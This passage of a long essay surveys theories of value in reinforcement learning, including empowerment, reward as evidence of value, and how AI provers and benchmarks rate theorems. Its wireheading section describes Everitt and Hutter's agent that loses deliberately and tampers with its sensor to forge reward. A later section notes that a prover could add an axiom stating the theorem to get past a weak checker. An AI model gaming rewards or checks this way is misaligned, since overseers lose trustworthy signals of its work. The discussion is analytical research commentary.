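She has a 0.72 chance of getting the theorem at all, and a 0.63 chance within three years. A value function that gave the theorem a reward of 1 and discounted by 0.9 a year would reduce all this to a single number, 0.54. According to Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6*, Ringstrom complained in a December 2025 talk that value functions are mere "scorecards".

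The planner also uses the times in the table to predict how other things will change, such as savings or thirst. If the lemma takes two years and the mathematician's savings fall by €10,000 a year, she will have €20,000 less when she finishes. The planner forecasts each of these things separately, so it doesn't need a table of every combination. It discards options that would let any of them get too bad, then searches through sequences of the remaining options.

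With options as the actions, the formula for empowerment can look much further ahead. Ringstrom and Schrater call a gain in empowerment *valence*:

$$\text{valence}=C(\text{state afterwards})-C(\text{state now}).$$

An agent can calculate this for anything it can model, including an object it met this morning.

In the talk, Ringstrom gave the example of a lost passport. Suppose a traveller can go on to any of 15 countries or return home, giving her 16 possible outcomes. Without her passport, she can only stay where she is, so her empowerment falls from 4 bits to 0. According to Ringstrom, she panics because she has lost these possible futures, with no negative reward signal involved.

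A defender of the reduction thesis would say that her predicted reward has fallen, because she expected to be in her own bed tomorrow and now expects a week of queues. The two explanations differ when someone has many options but all of them are bad. A prisoner who can choose among 16 jails has 4 bits of control, and a free woman who can choose among 4 pleasant towns has 2, but hardly anyone would rather be the prisoner.

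The demonstrations so far are simulations on small grids, with a few extra variables for thirst, temperature or completed tasks. In one, a honey badger has to fetch a key before it collects honey and flowers, because their smell would wake the bear guarding the key. The badger moves in the direction it intends 95% of the time, and its best plan succeeds with a probability of 0.3. In another, an agent has to earn $10 by making ten trips with three stops each. There are about 200 trillion possible sequences of 30 stops. If a whole trip is added as a fourth option, the agent can search only ten steps deep, which reduces the number of sequences to about a million.

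Ringstrom and Schrater's most direct result about value is a map of the key's value from each square. The key had value only near the locked door when they calculated empowerment from single moves, but across the whole grid when they used options. However, they gave the agent a model in which keys already open doors, so the simulation doesn't show that the agent could have discovered this. They also acknowledge that the search can still grow exponentially, that their planner is too cautious, and that they have no method yet for finding the best plans that adapt to chance events.

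### Can it explain a new goal?

Ringstrom's talk was part of a series of debates that Hadi Vafaii organised at UC Berkeley from October 2025 to January 2026. According to Sensorimotor AI's summary of the last session, Ringstrom gave reinforcement learning a 0% chance of explaining how someone decides to move to a new city and start a new career. He thinks it cannot account for how someone invents a goal.

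Empowerment explains only part of such a decision. Suppose a woman could choose from 8 careers where she lives now and 32 in the city. Moving would raise her empowerment from 3 bits to 5, which gives her a reason to move but not a reason to become a teacher once she gets there. The agent in the simulations didn't invent its goals either, since its model already specified every place where an action would have a special effect.

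Sommer, who favours predicted information gain as an account of exploration, objected that empowerment is "too compulsive" to be a general principle. He said that someone balancing a pole wants it to stay upright and still, so her actions and sensations share little information.

Jung and colleagues had tested almost exactly this case. Their agent knew the physics of a pendulum, looked three steps ahead and always moved towards the state with the highest empowerment. It swung the pendulum up and balanced it in nearly the same way as a controller they had optimised for the task. Empowerment measures what the agent *could* bring about from a state, and from upright a small push can send the pole either way, even though Sommer is probably right that little information passes from action to sensation while the pole is still. The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of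 starting positions.

That answers Sommer's example but not his general worry. In these tasks, falling over leaves the agent with little or no control, so a drive for control and a drive to stay upright lead to much the same behavior. Jung and colleagues also had to set the look-ahead and the amount of noise for each task by trial and error. Ringstrom replied to Sommer that empowerment is necessary, because he knows of no other measure from information theory that can explain how things become valuable in a particular context. Sommer conceded that it can matter in some contexts but still denied that it is universal.

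Vafaii asked the participants how much of biological behaviour standard reinforcement learning explains. Sommer and Eli Sennesh said 10%, Adam Lowet and Anne Collins 10 to 20%, Niels Leadholm 20%, and Ringstrom 20 to 30%. These are informal opinions from six people, and it isn't clear what a percentage of behaviour means. Lowet, who had argued for reinforcement learning, pointed out that the basal ganglia, the brain structure most closely associated with it, make up only 1.5% of the brain's volume. Even if the estimates are right, they are weak evidence against the reduction thesis, because reward could still determine where people choose to walk, though perception and walking themselves may owe little to reward learning.

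The participants also designed an imaginary rover that would have to survive on Mars. Leadholm added empowerment, and others added features such as a battery monitor and a sense of time. According to Sensorimotor AI's summary, the rover survives but "doesn't yet know what to do".

### Status, fun and beauty

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks a few general drives, including one for empowerment, can explain much of what people want. A baby learns to control its limbs because it seeks control in general. It then discovers that its parents' beliefs and moods affect what it can do, and tries to control those too. He thinks people come to want status in this way, and that fun is probably a by-product of seeking options and information. He makes an exception for values related to sex.

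Steven Byrnes disagrees in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, a post that includes Cannell's replies. He argues that infants can't realistically calculate which actions will lead to empowerment, and that people instead have many separate innate drives that together approximate a drive for it. Fear of heights, for example, preserves a person's options by keeping her away from cliffs. Adults also often gain power without aiming at it. A quick-tempered man may gain power because others learn not to cross him, though he doesn't lose his temper for that reason.

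They also disagree about why people like to look at rivers. Cannell attributes it mostly to information, since the light and weather keep changing and the view suggests that you could go out and explore. Byrnes replies that someone who has had the same view for three years learns almost nothing new from it. He suspects that a simple innate circuit responds to some crude visual pattern that once helped guide our ancestors to good habitats. He admits that neither theory makes sharp predictions about which pictures people will hang on their walls.

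In a further exchange, Byrnes suggested several kinds of evidence for deciding whether a drive is innate. One is behaviour that appears before an animal could have learned it, as when young mice run from an approaching bird the first time they meet one. Another is behaviour whose benefit comes too late to reinforce it. For instance, many young animals play-fight, which presumably makes them better fighters as adults.

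Cannell answered that empowerment is useful because it stands in for distant benefits. His cat has learned to escape from his dog during their games, and he thinks this is because a pinned cat can do very little. This explains why the cat runs away once a game has begun but, as Byrnes pointed out, not why the two animals start to play when they could ignore each other.

Byrnes also cited heritability. If people wanted status only because it is useful for other things, it would be odd for their genes to affect how much they want it. Cannell replied that genes could do this by changing the balance between general drives, such as curiosity and the desire for control. That seems possible, but it is harder to explain laughter this way, or why rats without a cortex still play.

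Another of Byrnes's tests is whether people still do or feel something when it gives them no power, such as envy towards a fictional character. Mathematics has an example in Pierre Wantzel's 1837 proof that no method using only a ruler and compass can trisect every angle. Suppose a geometer thought she could find any one of 16 constructions, and a proof of this kind convinces her that 12 of them are impossible. Her empowerment, by her own model, has fallen by 2 bits. Mathematicians prize such proofs, even though a loss of empowerment should make them feel something like the traveller's panic.

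Cannell could reply that the 12 constructions were never within her reach, so the proof took nothing from her and may save her years of wasted effort. This explains well why the proof is useful, but it relies on the information's value for her decisions. It leaves out her admiration for the proof, which she may feel even if she never meant to attempt any of the constructions.

### A new currency

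Empowerment weakens the argument that a static reward function cannot value what is new. Jung and colleagues calculate empowerment by the same formula in every task, and it can still give a new key or lemma a value that isn't arbitrary. But the key or lemma may be valuable only as a means.

Ringstrom and Schrater stress that nothing in their theory is "received". The agent works out the gain from its model, and the gain builds up in the agent's own structure and state. This does differ from a score that arrives through a dedicated channel, but it doesn't turn means into ends. The man who gives his sister penicillin receives no signal for doing so, and penicillin is still a means to saving her.

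If the mathematician valued a lemma only for the options it gave her, she would exchange it for anything else that gave her as many. A driving licence that let her visit 16 towns instead of 4 would also be worth 2 bits. Perhaps some mathematicians would be indifferent between the lemma and the licence, but most would also care which lemma it was.

A better defence is that knowledge is part of her power rather than a means to it. Knowing the lemma is part of being able to prove 16 theorems, much as Mill thought that virtue could become part of a person's happiness. If she valued power for its own sake, she could value the lemma as part of it. But a lemma that didn't help her prove other theorems would still be worth nothing to her, however much it explained.

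It is also unclear whether people value power for its own sake. They may have learned to like having options because options usually led to food, money or praise. Options would then be a conditioned reinforcer, which would fit the reduction thesis well. Defenders of an innate drive would have to add something very abstract to the core and answer Byrnes's doubt about what infants can calculate.

People normally want options so that they can use them, and using one often means giving up others. Suppose the mathematician has 16 possible projects and one of them would take up the rest of her career. Committing to it reduces her empowerment from 4 bits to 0. Byrnes raised a similar problem for an AI that wanted people to have as much power as possible in the future, since it would never want them to spend that power on love, beauty or fun. Cannell answered that empowerment is meant to approximate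 only the long-term part of what people value, and that the AI could learn the short-term part separately. This is a sensible repair, but it makes empowerment a means to whatever people turn out to want, and the lemma a means to empowerment.

The hardest problem for a theory of mathematical value is deciding what to count as an outcome. In one minute the mathematician could write down any of a million trivial sums, such as 317 + 482 = 799. If each counts as a separate outcome, she has about 20 bits of empowerment without proving anything interesting, and a lemma that adds 12 theorems to the million sums is worth less than 0.00002 bits. To make the lemma worth 2 bits, she has to leave out the sums and count only theorems that matter, which is circular because the theory was supposed to explain why some theorems matter to her and others don't.

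Someone whose future is short also has little empowerment to gain. A ninety-year-old mathematician who expects to live one more year can reach few further proofs, but she may still want to spend that year on her theorem.

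## Reward as evidence of value

At UMass Amherst's First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium in May 2026, Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defended *evidentialism about reward*, the view that reward signals are evidence of value and that the agent aims at the value. He thereby rejects an assumption shared by most defenders of innate reward and most defenders of acquired goals, that an agent aims at the same thing it learns from. The two groups disagree only about where reward comes from. A doctor uses a thermometer to find out whether a patient has a fever, but her aim is to treat the patient, not to lower the reading. Similarly, a mathematician's delight when a lemma works out would be evidence that the work is worth doing, not the reason for doing it.

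### The puzzle of reward

In standard reinforcement learning, reward both updates the agent's estimates and is what the agent tries to get. A chess program's reward plays both roles because a designer made it that way. De Font-Reaulx uses the term *puzzle of reward* for the problem that nothing in people seems able to play both.

Innate signals such as sweetness and pain are simple enough to train an animal, but they make poor goals. If people aimed at them, science and love would be mere means, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signals. Yet people see compulsive phone scrolling as a problem, and can sometimes resist it when they reflect.

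Acquired goals, such as proving Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), are better candidates for what people aim at. Besides the regress of standards, de Font-Reaulx objects that such goals play a very different role from calories. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because participants in Molinaro and Collins's experiments learned from arbitrary pictures that stood for success.

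De Font-Reaulx compares reward with vision. Light from a tree produces a pattern on the retina, and the brain uses the pattern to judge how far away the tree is. The judgement is about the tree, not the retina. Likewise, a reward signal changes how much someone values a thing without itself being what she values. Philosophers have long drawn a similar comparison between desire and perception. McCormack (2023) uses "perceptualism" for the view that a desire represents its object as good, in a way analogous to perception.

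### A hidden parameter

In the formal version, a hidden parameter $\theta$ fixes the *basic value* $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in $s'$. The agent never observes $\theta$. It has a belief $b(\theta)$ about it, and after each observation $o$ it revises that belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\propto P(o\mid s,a,s',\theta)\,b_{\text{old}}(\theta).$$

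The agent estimates a state's value by averaging over all possible $\theta$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal reveals basic value perfectly.

Suppose the mathematician is a student who gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that theorems are valuable. She proves a small one and feels delighted. If theorems are valuable, she had a 0.8 chance of feeling this way, and if they aren't, a 0.2 chance. Her belief rises to

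$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.8.$$

A second, independent delight would raise it to 0.94, while a proof that gave her no delight would bring it back to 0.5. She can also revise her belief without any signal. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

The brain may not do these calculations, but temporal-difference learning can reach the same answer. The learner simply uses $o$ where it would normally use the reward. If it stores a separate value for each state and the signal is right on average,

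$$E[o\mid s,a,s']=u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s'),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, its estimates converge on the true values. For example, if finishing a proof has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the learned value settles at 1, provided that the learning rate gradually shrinks.

If the reward signal is wrong on average, the agent learns the wrong values. De Font-Reaulx describes an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar. Suppose vegetables have a basic value of 3 and a signal of 1, while cake has a basic value of 1 and a signal of 4. The agent learns to rank cake above vegetables, and further meals reinforce the mistake.

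### What a drug can show

*Wireheading* means producing the reward signal directly, without the events it normally responds to. Suppose the student takes a drug that makes her feel delighted whatever she has just done. She would have felt the delight with certainty whether or not theorems are valuable, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 1}=0.5,$$

and her belief doesn't move. If she only suspects the drug, and gives it a probability of 0.5, her belief rises a little, to 0.6. De Font-Reaulx compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know what causes it. An agent that wanted the signal should press the button, but an agent that wants basic value learns nothing from pressing it.

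This makes the drug useless as evidence, but that alone doesn't make it bad to take. One reason to refuse is that a permanent drug would destroy all later evidence. Suppose a career in mathematics would be worth 10 if theorems are valuable and 0 if they aren't, and a career in law would be worth 6 either way. At a belief of 0.5, the student should choose law. But if she first proves one theorem without the drug, her belief is equally likely to rise to 0.8, where mathematics is worth 8, or fall to 0.2, where law is still better. By the same calculation as for the builder's two bridge designs, the evidence from the proof is worth 1 to her. More generally, an agent that is unsure what is valuable has a reason to avoid choices it can't reverse.

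However, the model doesn't rule out that basic value lies in pleasant feelings. If it does, the person who presses the button has made no mistake. Some people say they would enter a machine that gave them perfect experiences, and evidentialism alone can't show that they are wrong.

A student using Bayes' rule discounts the drug's signal because they know its cause, but a temporal-difference learner has no way to use that knowledge, so each dose raises the stored value of taking the drug. The convergence result doesn't apply here, because it assumes the signal is right on average. People who use heroin know what caused the high, and many still become addicted.

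De Font-Reaulx can reply that reward is pre-reflective evidence. A craving may persist after you understand it, just as some optical illusions persist after you measure the lines. That is plausible, but it means that resisting the drug depends on how far reflection can overrule trained values.

*Reward Function Design* offers a simpler account of how an agent's aims can differ from its reward signal. In many reinforcement-learning systems, planning relies on the learned value function rather than the reward itself. Training makes the two similar, but they differ in unfamiliar situations. Learned values are then enough to explain why someone who has never tried heroin refuses it, so there is no need to assume a hidden quantity. After the first dose, a plain value learner should start to want the drug, while a reflective evidentialist should not. Addiction is evidence for the simpler account.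 Hospital patients who enjoy morphine and never seek it again fit evidentialism better, though this may only be because a short course of treatment trains them less.

### Agents that forge their own evidence

An agent can treat reward as evidence and still wirehead. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess-playing agent that is unsure what its designers want. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. A neutral result is worth 0 under both hypotheses. The agent can also tamper with its sensor to make the sensor always read 1.

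The agent works out that if it lost and the sensor read 1, it would become certain that losing is good. It would then value the loss at 1, which is better than 0. So it loses on purpose and fakes the reading. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. The agent goes wrong because it judges the plan by the belief it will have afterwards and treats the forged reading as real evidence.

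Their remedy permits only actions for which the agent's forecast of the reading agrees with its present beliefs about what is valuable. If the agent plans to lose and tamper, it is certain that the reading will be 1, but it believes there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves a 1, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing without tampering has an expected value of $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times 1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral result. The principle is that nobody should expect to change her mind in a particular direction just by deciding to look. Seeing milk when you open the fridge shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk inside if you are holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Similarly, if the mathematician surrounds herself with people who will praise anything, their praise shouldn't raise her opinion of her theorem.

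De Font-Reaulx claims only that a *rational* evidentialist agent doesn't wirehead. This example shows that such an agent needs either a rule like Everitt and Hutter's or an accurate model of how its signals can go wrong. Everitt and Hutter fear that designers will find such a model too hard to specify in most settings. People have a partial model, which covers drugs and flattery but probably misses many subtler influences.

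Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that some assumption about errors is unavoidable. Suppose every year of the mathematician's life has a true value between 0 and 1, and ten years of proving theorems have a total value of 7. In a second possible world, each true value $v$ is $1-v$ instead, and her signals err in a way that makes her experience identical. The same ten years are worth 3 there. Unless she can rule out some kinds of error, she can't tell from her experience which world she is in.

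Milder assumptions may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two misleading states in which an agent that treats reward as evidence still does almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, the agent can settle in one worth 0.1 and never discover that another is worth 1.

According to Everitt and colleagues, the problem arises because such an agent learns about a situation only while it is in it, so nothing contradicts an exaggerated signal. If the agent can observe the situation's value from elsewhere, and at most $q$ viewpoints are corrupt, a majority vote among more than $2q$ of them gives the right answer. With one corrupt viewpoint, three are enough. The mathematician could judge her theorem while elated at finishing it, again on a tired morning, and again after a colleague has explained its faults. This protects her from a passing mood, but not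 from an innate bias that affects all three judgments.

### Discovering values and choosing them

John Wentworth and David Lorell defended a similar view in their 2024 essay "We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap". They start from ordinary remarks such as "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and it was dull." Someone who says this treats her own values as something she can be wrong about. According to Wentworth and Lorell, she learns about them from reward just as she learns other facts from other evidence.

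In their example, a person enjoys eating escamoles, then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, he attributes the disgust to a hard-wired aversion to insects, so he counts it as weaker evidence about what he values and partly restores his good opinion of the dish. The mathematician might do the same with a rival's proof. She feels distaste for it, remembers that she feels this way about everything he writes, and decides to read it again.

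One objection in the essay's comments is that people learn about things, not about their values. Someone who tries a new food and dislikes it has learned what it tastes like. But when someone gives up an ambition she had as a teenager, her values have changed, and we don't need to assume that some deeper value stayed the same throughout.

A further objection is that people partly choose their values, because what someone believes about her values can affect what she finds rewarding. Suppose a student enjoys 80% of her working days if she thinks of herself as a mathematician, but only 20% if she thinks she should have been a lawyer. Either belief would produce evidence that confirms it. She could settle permanently into either, and her enjoyment wouldn't show that the belief had been true before she adopted it. But she can choose her values only as far as her beliefs influence her rewards,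 and few people could come to love sorting the post by deciding that they do.

Signals may also fail to settle what counts as an error. If the mathematician finds proofs dull while she is depressed, she can conclude that the illness distorted her signals or that she values proofs only when she is well, and both conclusions fit everything she has felt. A defence of the essay compares values to the temperature of a gas. In a Bayesian model, knowing the speed of every molecule still leaves a tiny uncertainty about the temperature, yet temperature remains a useful idea. Uncertainty about values can be much larger, since people who agree about all the facts can disagree completely about the perfect-experience machine. The defence attributes such disagreements to different prior beliefs. If so, part of what each person values comes from her prior, and no signal could show her that it was mistaken.

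Wentworth and Lorell claim that the brain models its values as if there were a fact for people to discover, but they don't claim that there must be one. In the comments, Lorell raised the question of what the "real values" behind reward are, and left it for later work.

### What the evidence is about

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man, Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can explain Kurt's psychology fully even if nothing is holy. Suppose Kurt crosses a continent to see a relic, learns that someone carved it last year, and goes home. His idea of holiness explains both journeys. Basic value could likewise explain what people do without being a real property of anything.

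This is a good defence of the idea as psychology. It does less to support the claim that some signals are misleading, since a signal can mislead only if there is something it can misrepresent. De Font-Reaulx treats it as a further question whether anything in the world makes value representations accurate. If nothing does, there is no true $\theta^*$ for the learner to converge on. If basic value is whatever drives motivation, then heroin has high basic value for an addict, and his signals were accurate. "She works on the theorem because she expects it to have basic value" would then add nothing to the fact that she works on it.

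Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* helps show what the view still needs. She considers agents that care about things they don't perceive, such as a woman in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa and never sees the result. If two states differ in reward but look the same under every possible test, no agent can learn which one it is in. But Kosoy proves that if the reward depends only on consequences that a test could reveal, then some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it. For example, a robot may have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It can see every ball perfectly, but has to weigh one of each to learn where they belong.

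The correctness of a proof passes Kosoy's test, because the mathematician can check it line by line. An experiment to estimate the basic value of a correct proof is harder to specify. If basic value were health, she could look for effects on her health, and would probably find few. If it were whatever she would still want after long reflection, she could reflect, and might find that the theorem has high basic value. Either definition would give evidentialism real content, but the theorem's value depends on which one we use, and defining basic value by its role doesn't settle that choice.

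Philosophers also dispute whether good and bad feelings represent anything. Carruthers (2023) contrasts *evaluativism*, the view that they represent goodness and badness, with *imperativism*, the view that they are more like commands. A command such as "more of this!" is neither true nor false, but it can still be evidence. An officer's order, for example, is evidence of what the officer wants. Imperativism would therefore complicate the comparison with vision without refuting the view that reward is evidence of value.

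The brain's side of the comparison is also uncertain. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that researchers have long debated whether the brain explicitly represents the values of actions. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that representations of reward and expected value don't fully account for a person's values. If she is right, even a perfect estimate of basic value would omit some of those values.

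### Ends, means and basic value

De Font-Reaulx concludes that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motive aims at expected basic value. This sounds like the reduction thesis with basic value in place of pleasure, but on evidentialism the theorem need not be a means to basic value. Penicillin is a means to saving someone's life because it helps to cause her survival, whereas the theorem may simply have basic value, and a collector who wants rare coins likewise doesn't want them as a means to rarity.

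His own model retains the distinction between ends and means. Suppose proving the theorem has a basic value of 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, and under both it leads to a salary that adds 0.5. If the mathematician gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.8, the theorem has an expected value of 0.8 as an end and 0.5 as a means, so it is worth $0.8+0.5=1.3$ to her. She can be unsure how much of a thing's value is of each kind, and perhaps "full stop" means only that.

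Whether the reduction thesis still holds depends on which hypotheses her brain can consider. If every possible $\theta$ gives basic value only to nourishment, safety and affection, she can value a theorem only as a means, whatever she learns. If some $\theta$ gives basic value to theorems, evidence could lead her to value them as ends. Her first beliefs and what her delight counts as evidence for can't all come from learning, so evidentialism ends the regress of standards at an innate starting point, though that starting point needn't be a list of rewards.

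De Font-Reaulx also holds that basic value never changes and that only people's estimates of it do. On this view, modular forms had the same basic value for the mathematician before she heard of them as they do now. Someone who thinks she came to value something new will reject this, and the signals she has received are consistent with both views.

Evidentialism predicts that when rewards stop, the effect on what a person values depends on why they stopped. Suppose a mathematician's belief that theorems are valuable stands at 0.8, and a year without praise or pleasure is four times as likely if they aren't valuable as if they are. Two such years would lower her belief to 0.5 and then 0.2. But if she knows that her admirers have retired and that a new medicine has dulled all her pleasures, those years are equally likely whether or not theorems are valuable, and her belief should stay at 0.8.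 By contrast, a stored prediction of reward would decay in both cases, and an independent end would survive both. If people's attachments depended on why the rewards had stopped, that would support evidentialism even if nobody could say what basic value is.

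## How machines rate theorems and abstractions

Engineers who train a program to prove theorems write its reward function themselves, whereas nobody can directly observe what a mathematician's brain rewards. This makes it easier to see in programs what a fixed reward can produce and what it leaves out. It is simple to write a reward for proving a given statement, but much harder to write one for choosing which statement to prove.

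### A reward for proofs

*Lean* is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a small program at its core, the *kernel*, checks every step of a proof. A reward function for a proof $p$ of a statement $s$ can therefore be very short:

$$r(s,p)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the checker accepts } p \text{ as a proof of } s\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, AI has improved so quickly at mathematics partly because answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes.

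In one common kind of training, the model makes several attempts to prove the same statement, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose the checker accepts two attempts out of eight. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successes score 0.75 above average and the six failures 0.25 below it. If the checker accepts none of the eight, or all of them, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore needs statements that the model can prove on some attempts but not all, and the reward function doesn't provide these.

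The checker has to be strict, because the model will learn to produce whatever the checker accepts. For instance, a model could add an axiom that states the theorem and then prove the theorem in one line. Comparator, a checker that Lean's developers maintain, prevents this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Comparator accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the given statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel check.

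A proof checker, however strict, gives a reward of 1 for a proof that 317 + 482 = 799 and would give the same for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model that could choose which statements to prove would do best by choosing simple sums, much as a person can get her rewards by adopting trivial goals, so something else has to choose the statements.

### Problems that people chose

The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems for the best-documented test of AI on unsolved problems. He runs a website that catalogues the problems Paul Erdős posed. Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 of the 652 open problems into a benchmark. Bloom selected them for interest and difficulty, and required that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in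 a high-level journal. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, calls this approach "highly subjective".

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. Astra brought its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, by people or machines.

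Many of those solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all produced by an unreleased model. People chose both the problems and which results to publish. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, relaying the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's team had assembled sets of unsolved problems to test its models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Rivalry also affected the choice of problems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it tried the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million dollars each, only after hearing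 that Anthropic had solved at least one.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, something in the system ranked possible questions, and it would be important to know what that was.

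The published accounts also don't specify what OpenAI rewarded during training, so these results don't show that a checker's verdict alone is enough to train such a model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but that OpenAI did not release the prompts.

Some of the results may also be incorrect. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, but a Lean proof guarantees only the statement in the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) examines OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow and finds that the Lean code does not faithfully translate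 the written paper, which in at least one place claims more than the code proves. Anders Hansen, who led that study, still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The same article reports three further claims that OpenAI made on 26 October. One concerns the foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics, and OpenAI has kept its 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

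A correct proof can still disappoint mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and only seven seemed relevant to him. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague couldn't understand the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it. A reliable checker could have established whether the statement was true, but he evidently wanted to understand why, and the checker's reward doesn't measure that.

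People still direct much of the formal work too. In Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*, a library of formal mathematics, AI systems write everything, but people direct and review the plans for what to include. The mathematician Lauren Williams told The Washington Post in June 2026 (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*) that scientists have to find the fruitful questions. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, she said, but that probably isn't an interesting question.

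### Keeping what makes proofs shorter

A system that sets its own problems needs a way to rate them without relying on mathematicians such as Bloom or Buzzard. It could rate statements by difficulty and prefer those its prover proves in two out of eight attempts. That would keep its training going, but a long, tedious calculation can be just as difficult as a deep theorem.

*Library learning* uses a different fixed standard. The system looks for pieces that recur in its solutions and stores each one under a name. It keeps a piece if doing so shortens the total description, which consists of the library and everything written using it.

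Suppose five proofs of 100 steps each share a 30-step lemma. Written out in full, they take 500 steps. If the system stores the lemma once, each proof needs its other 70 steps and one more to call the lemma, so the total is

$$30+5\times(70+1)=385.$$

If only one proof uses the lemma, the total rises from 100 steps to $30+71=101$, and storing the lemma isn't worthwhile. In general, a lemma of $L$ steps that appears once in each of $n$ proofs saves

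$$nL-(L+n)$$

steps, which is 115 in the first case and −1 in the second.

A proof can be much longer when a result it needs isn't already stored. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, with an 18-page proof. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's standard library didn't yet contain. The written proof could cite that result, but the Lean version had to derive it from first principles.

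Like empowerment, this measure values new abstractions by a fixed rule, and only as means. If another lemma also saved 115 steps, it would rate the two equally.

The measure also depends on which proofs the system has to shorten. A three-step lemma about carrying digits would save nearly two million steps in a million sums. A theorem that answers an old question but never appears in a later proof would count as a waste of one step. Mathematicians often care more about the theorem, which suggests they don't rate results by how many proof steps they save.

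### What mathematicians single out

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested several ratings against mathematicians' choices. The main data came from Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean. Its contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files. Curators had put some theorems on lists, such as one of 100 famous theorems, and 1,684 had names, like Fermat's little theorem.

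Gangloff tested each rating on pairs of theorems from the same subfield, one that people had singled out and one that they hadn't. The score was the share of pairs in which the rating put the singled-out theorem higher, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect rating would give 1.

| Rating | Marked as a main result | On a list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
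| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the tree of results beneath the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features available once the theorem has a proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All those features plus the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Use in later proofs did worst. Adding it to the features available when someone proves a theorem changed the scores by no more than 0.003. In library learning, a lemma saves more the more often it is used, so this result is some evidence that what makes a lemma worth storing differs from what makes a theorem worth pointing out. It also counts against the idea that mathematicians prize theorems mainly as tools for proving others. The reduction thesis as a whole could still hold, since mathematicians could have learned to admire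 certain theorems because those theorems bring admiration.

A single set of weights worked for all three groups. For main results, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the group's own weights 0.783, so the shared ones kept

$$\frac{0.758-0.5}{0.783-0.5}\approx 91\%$$

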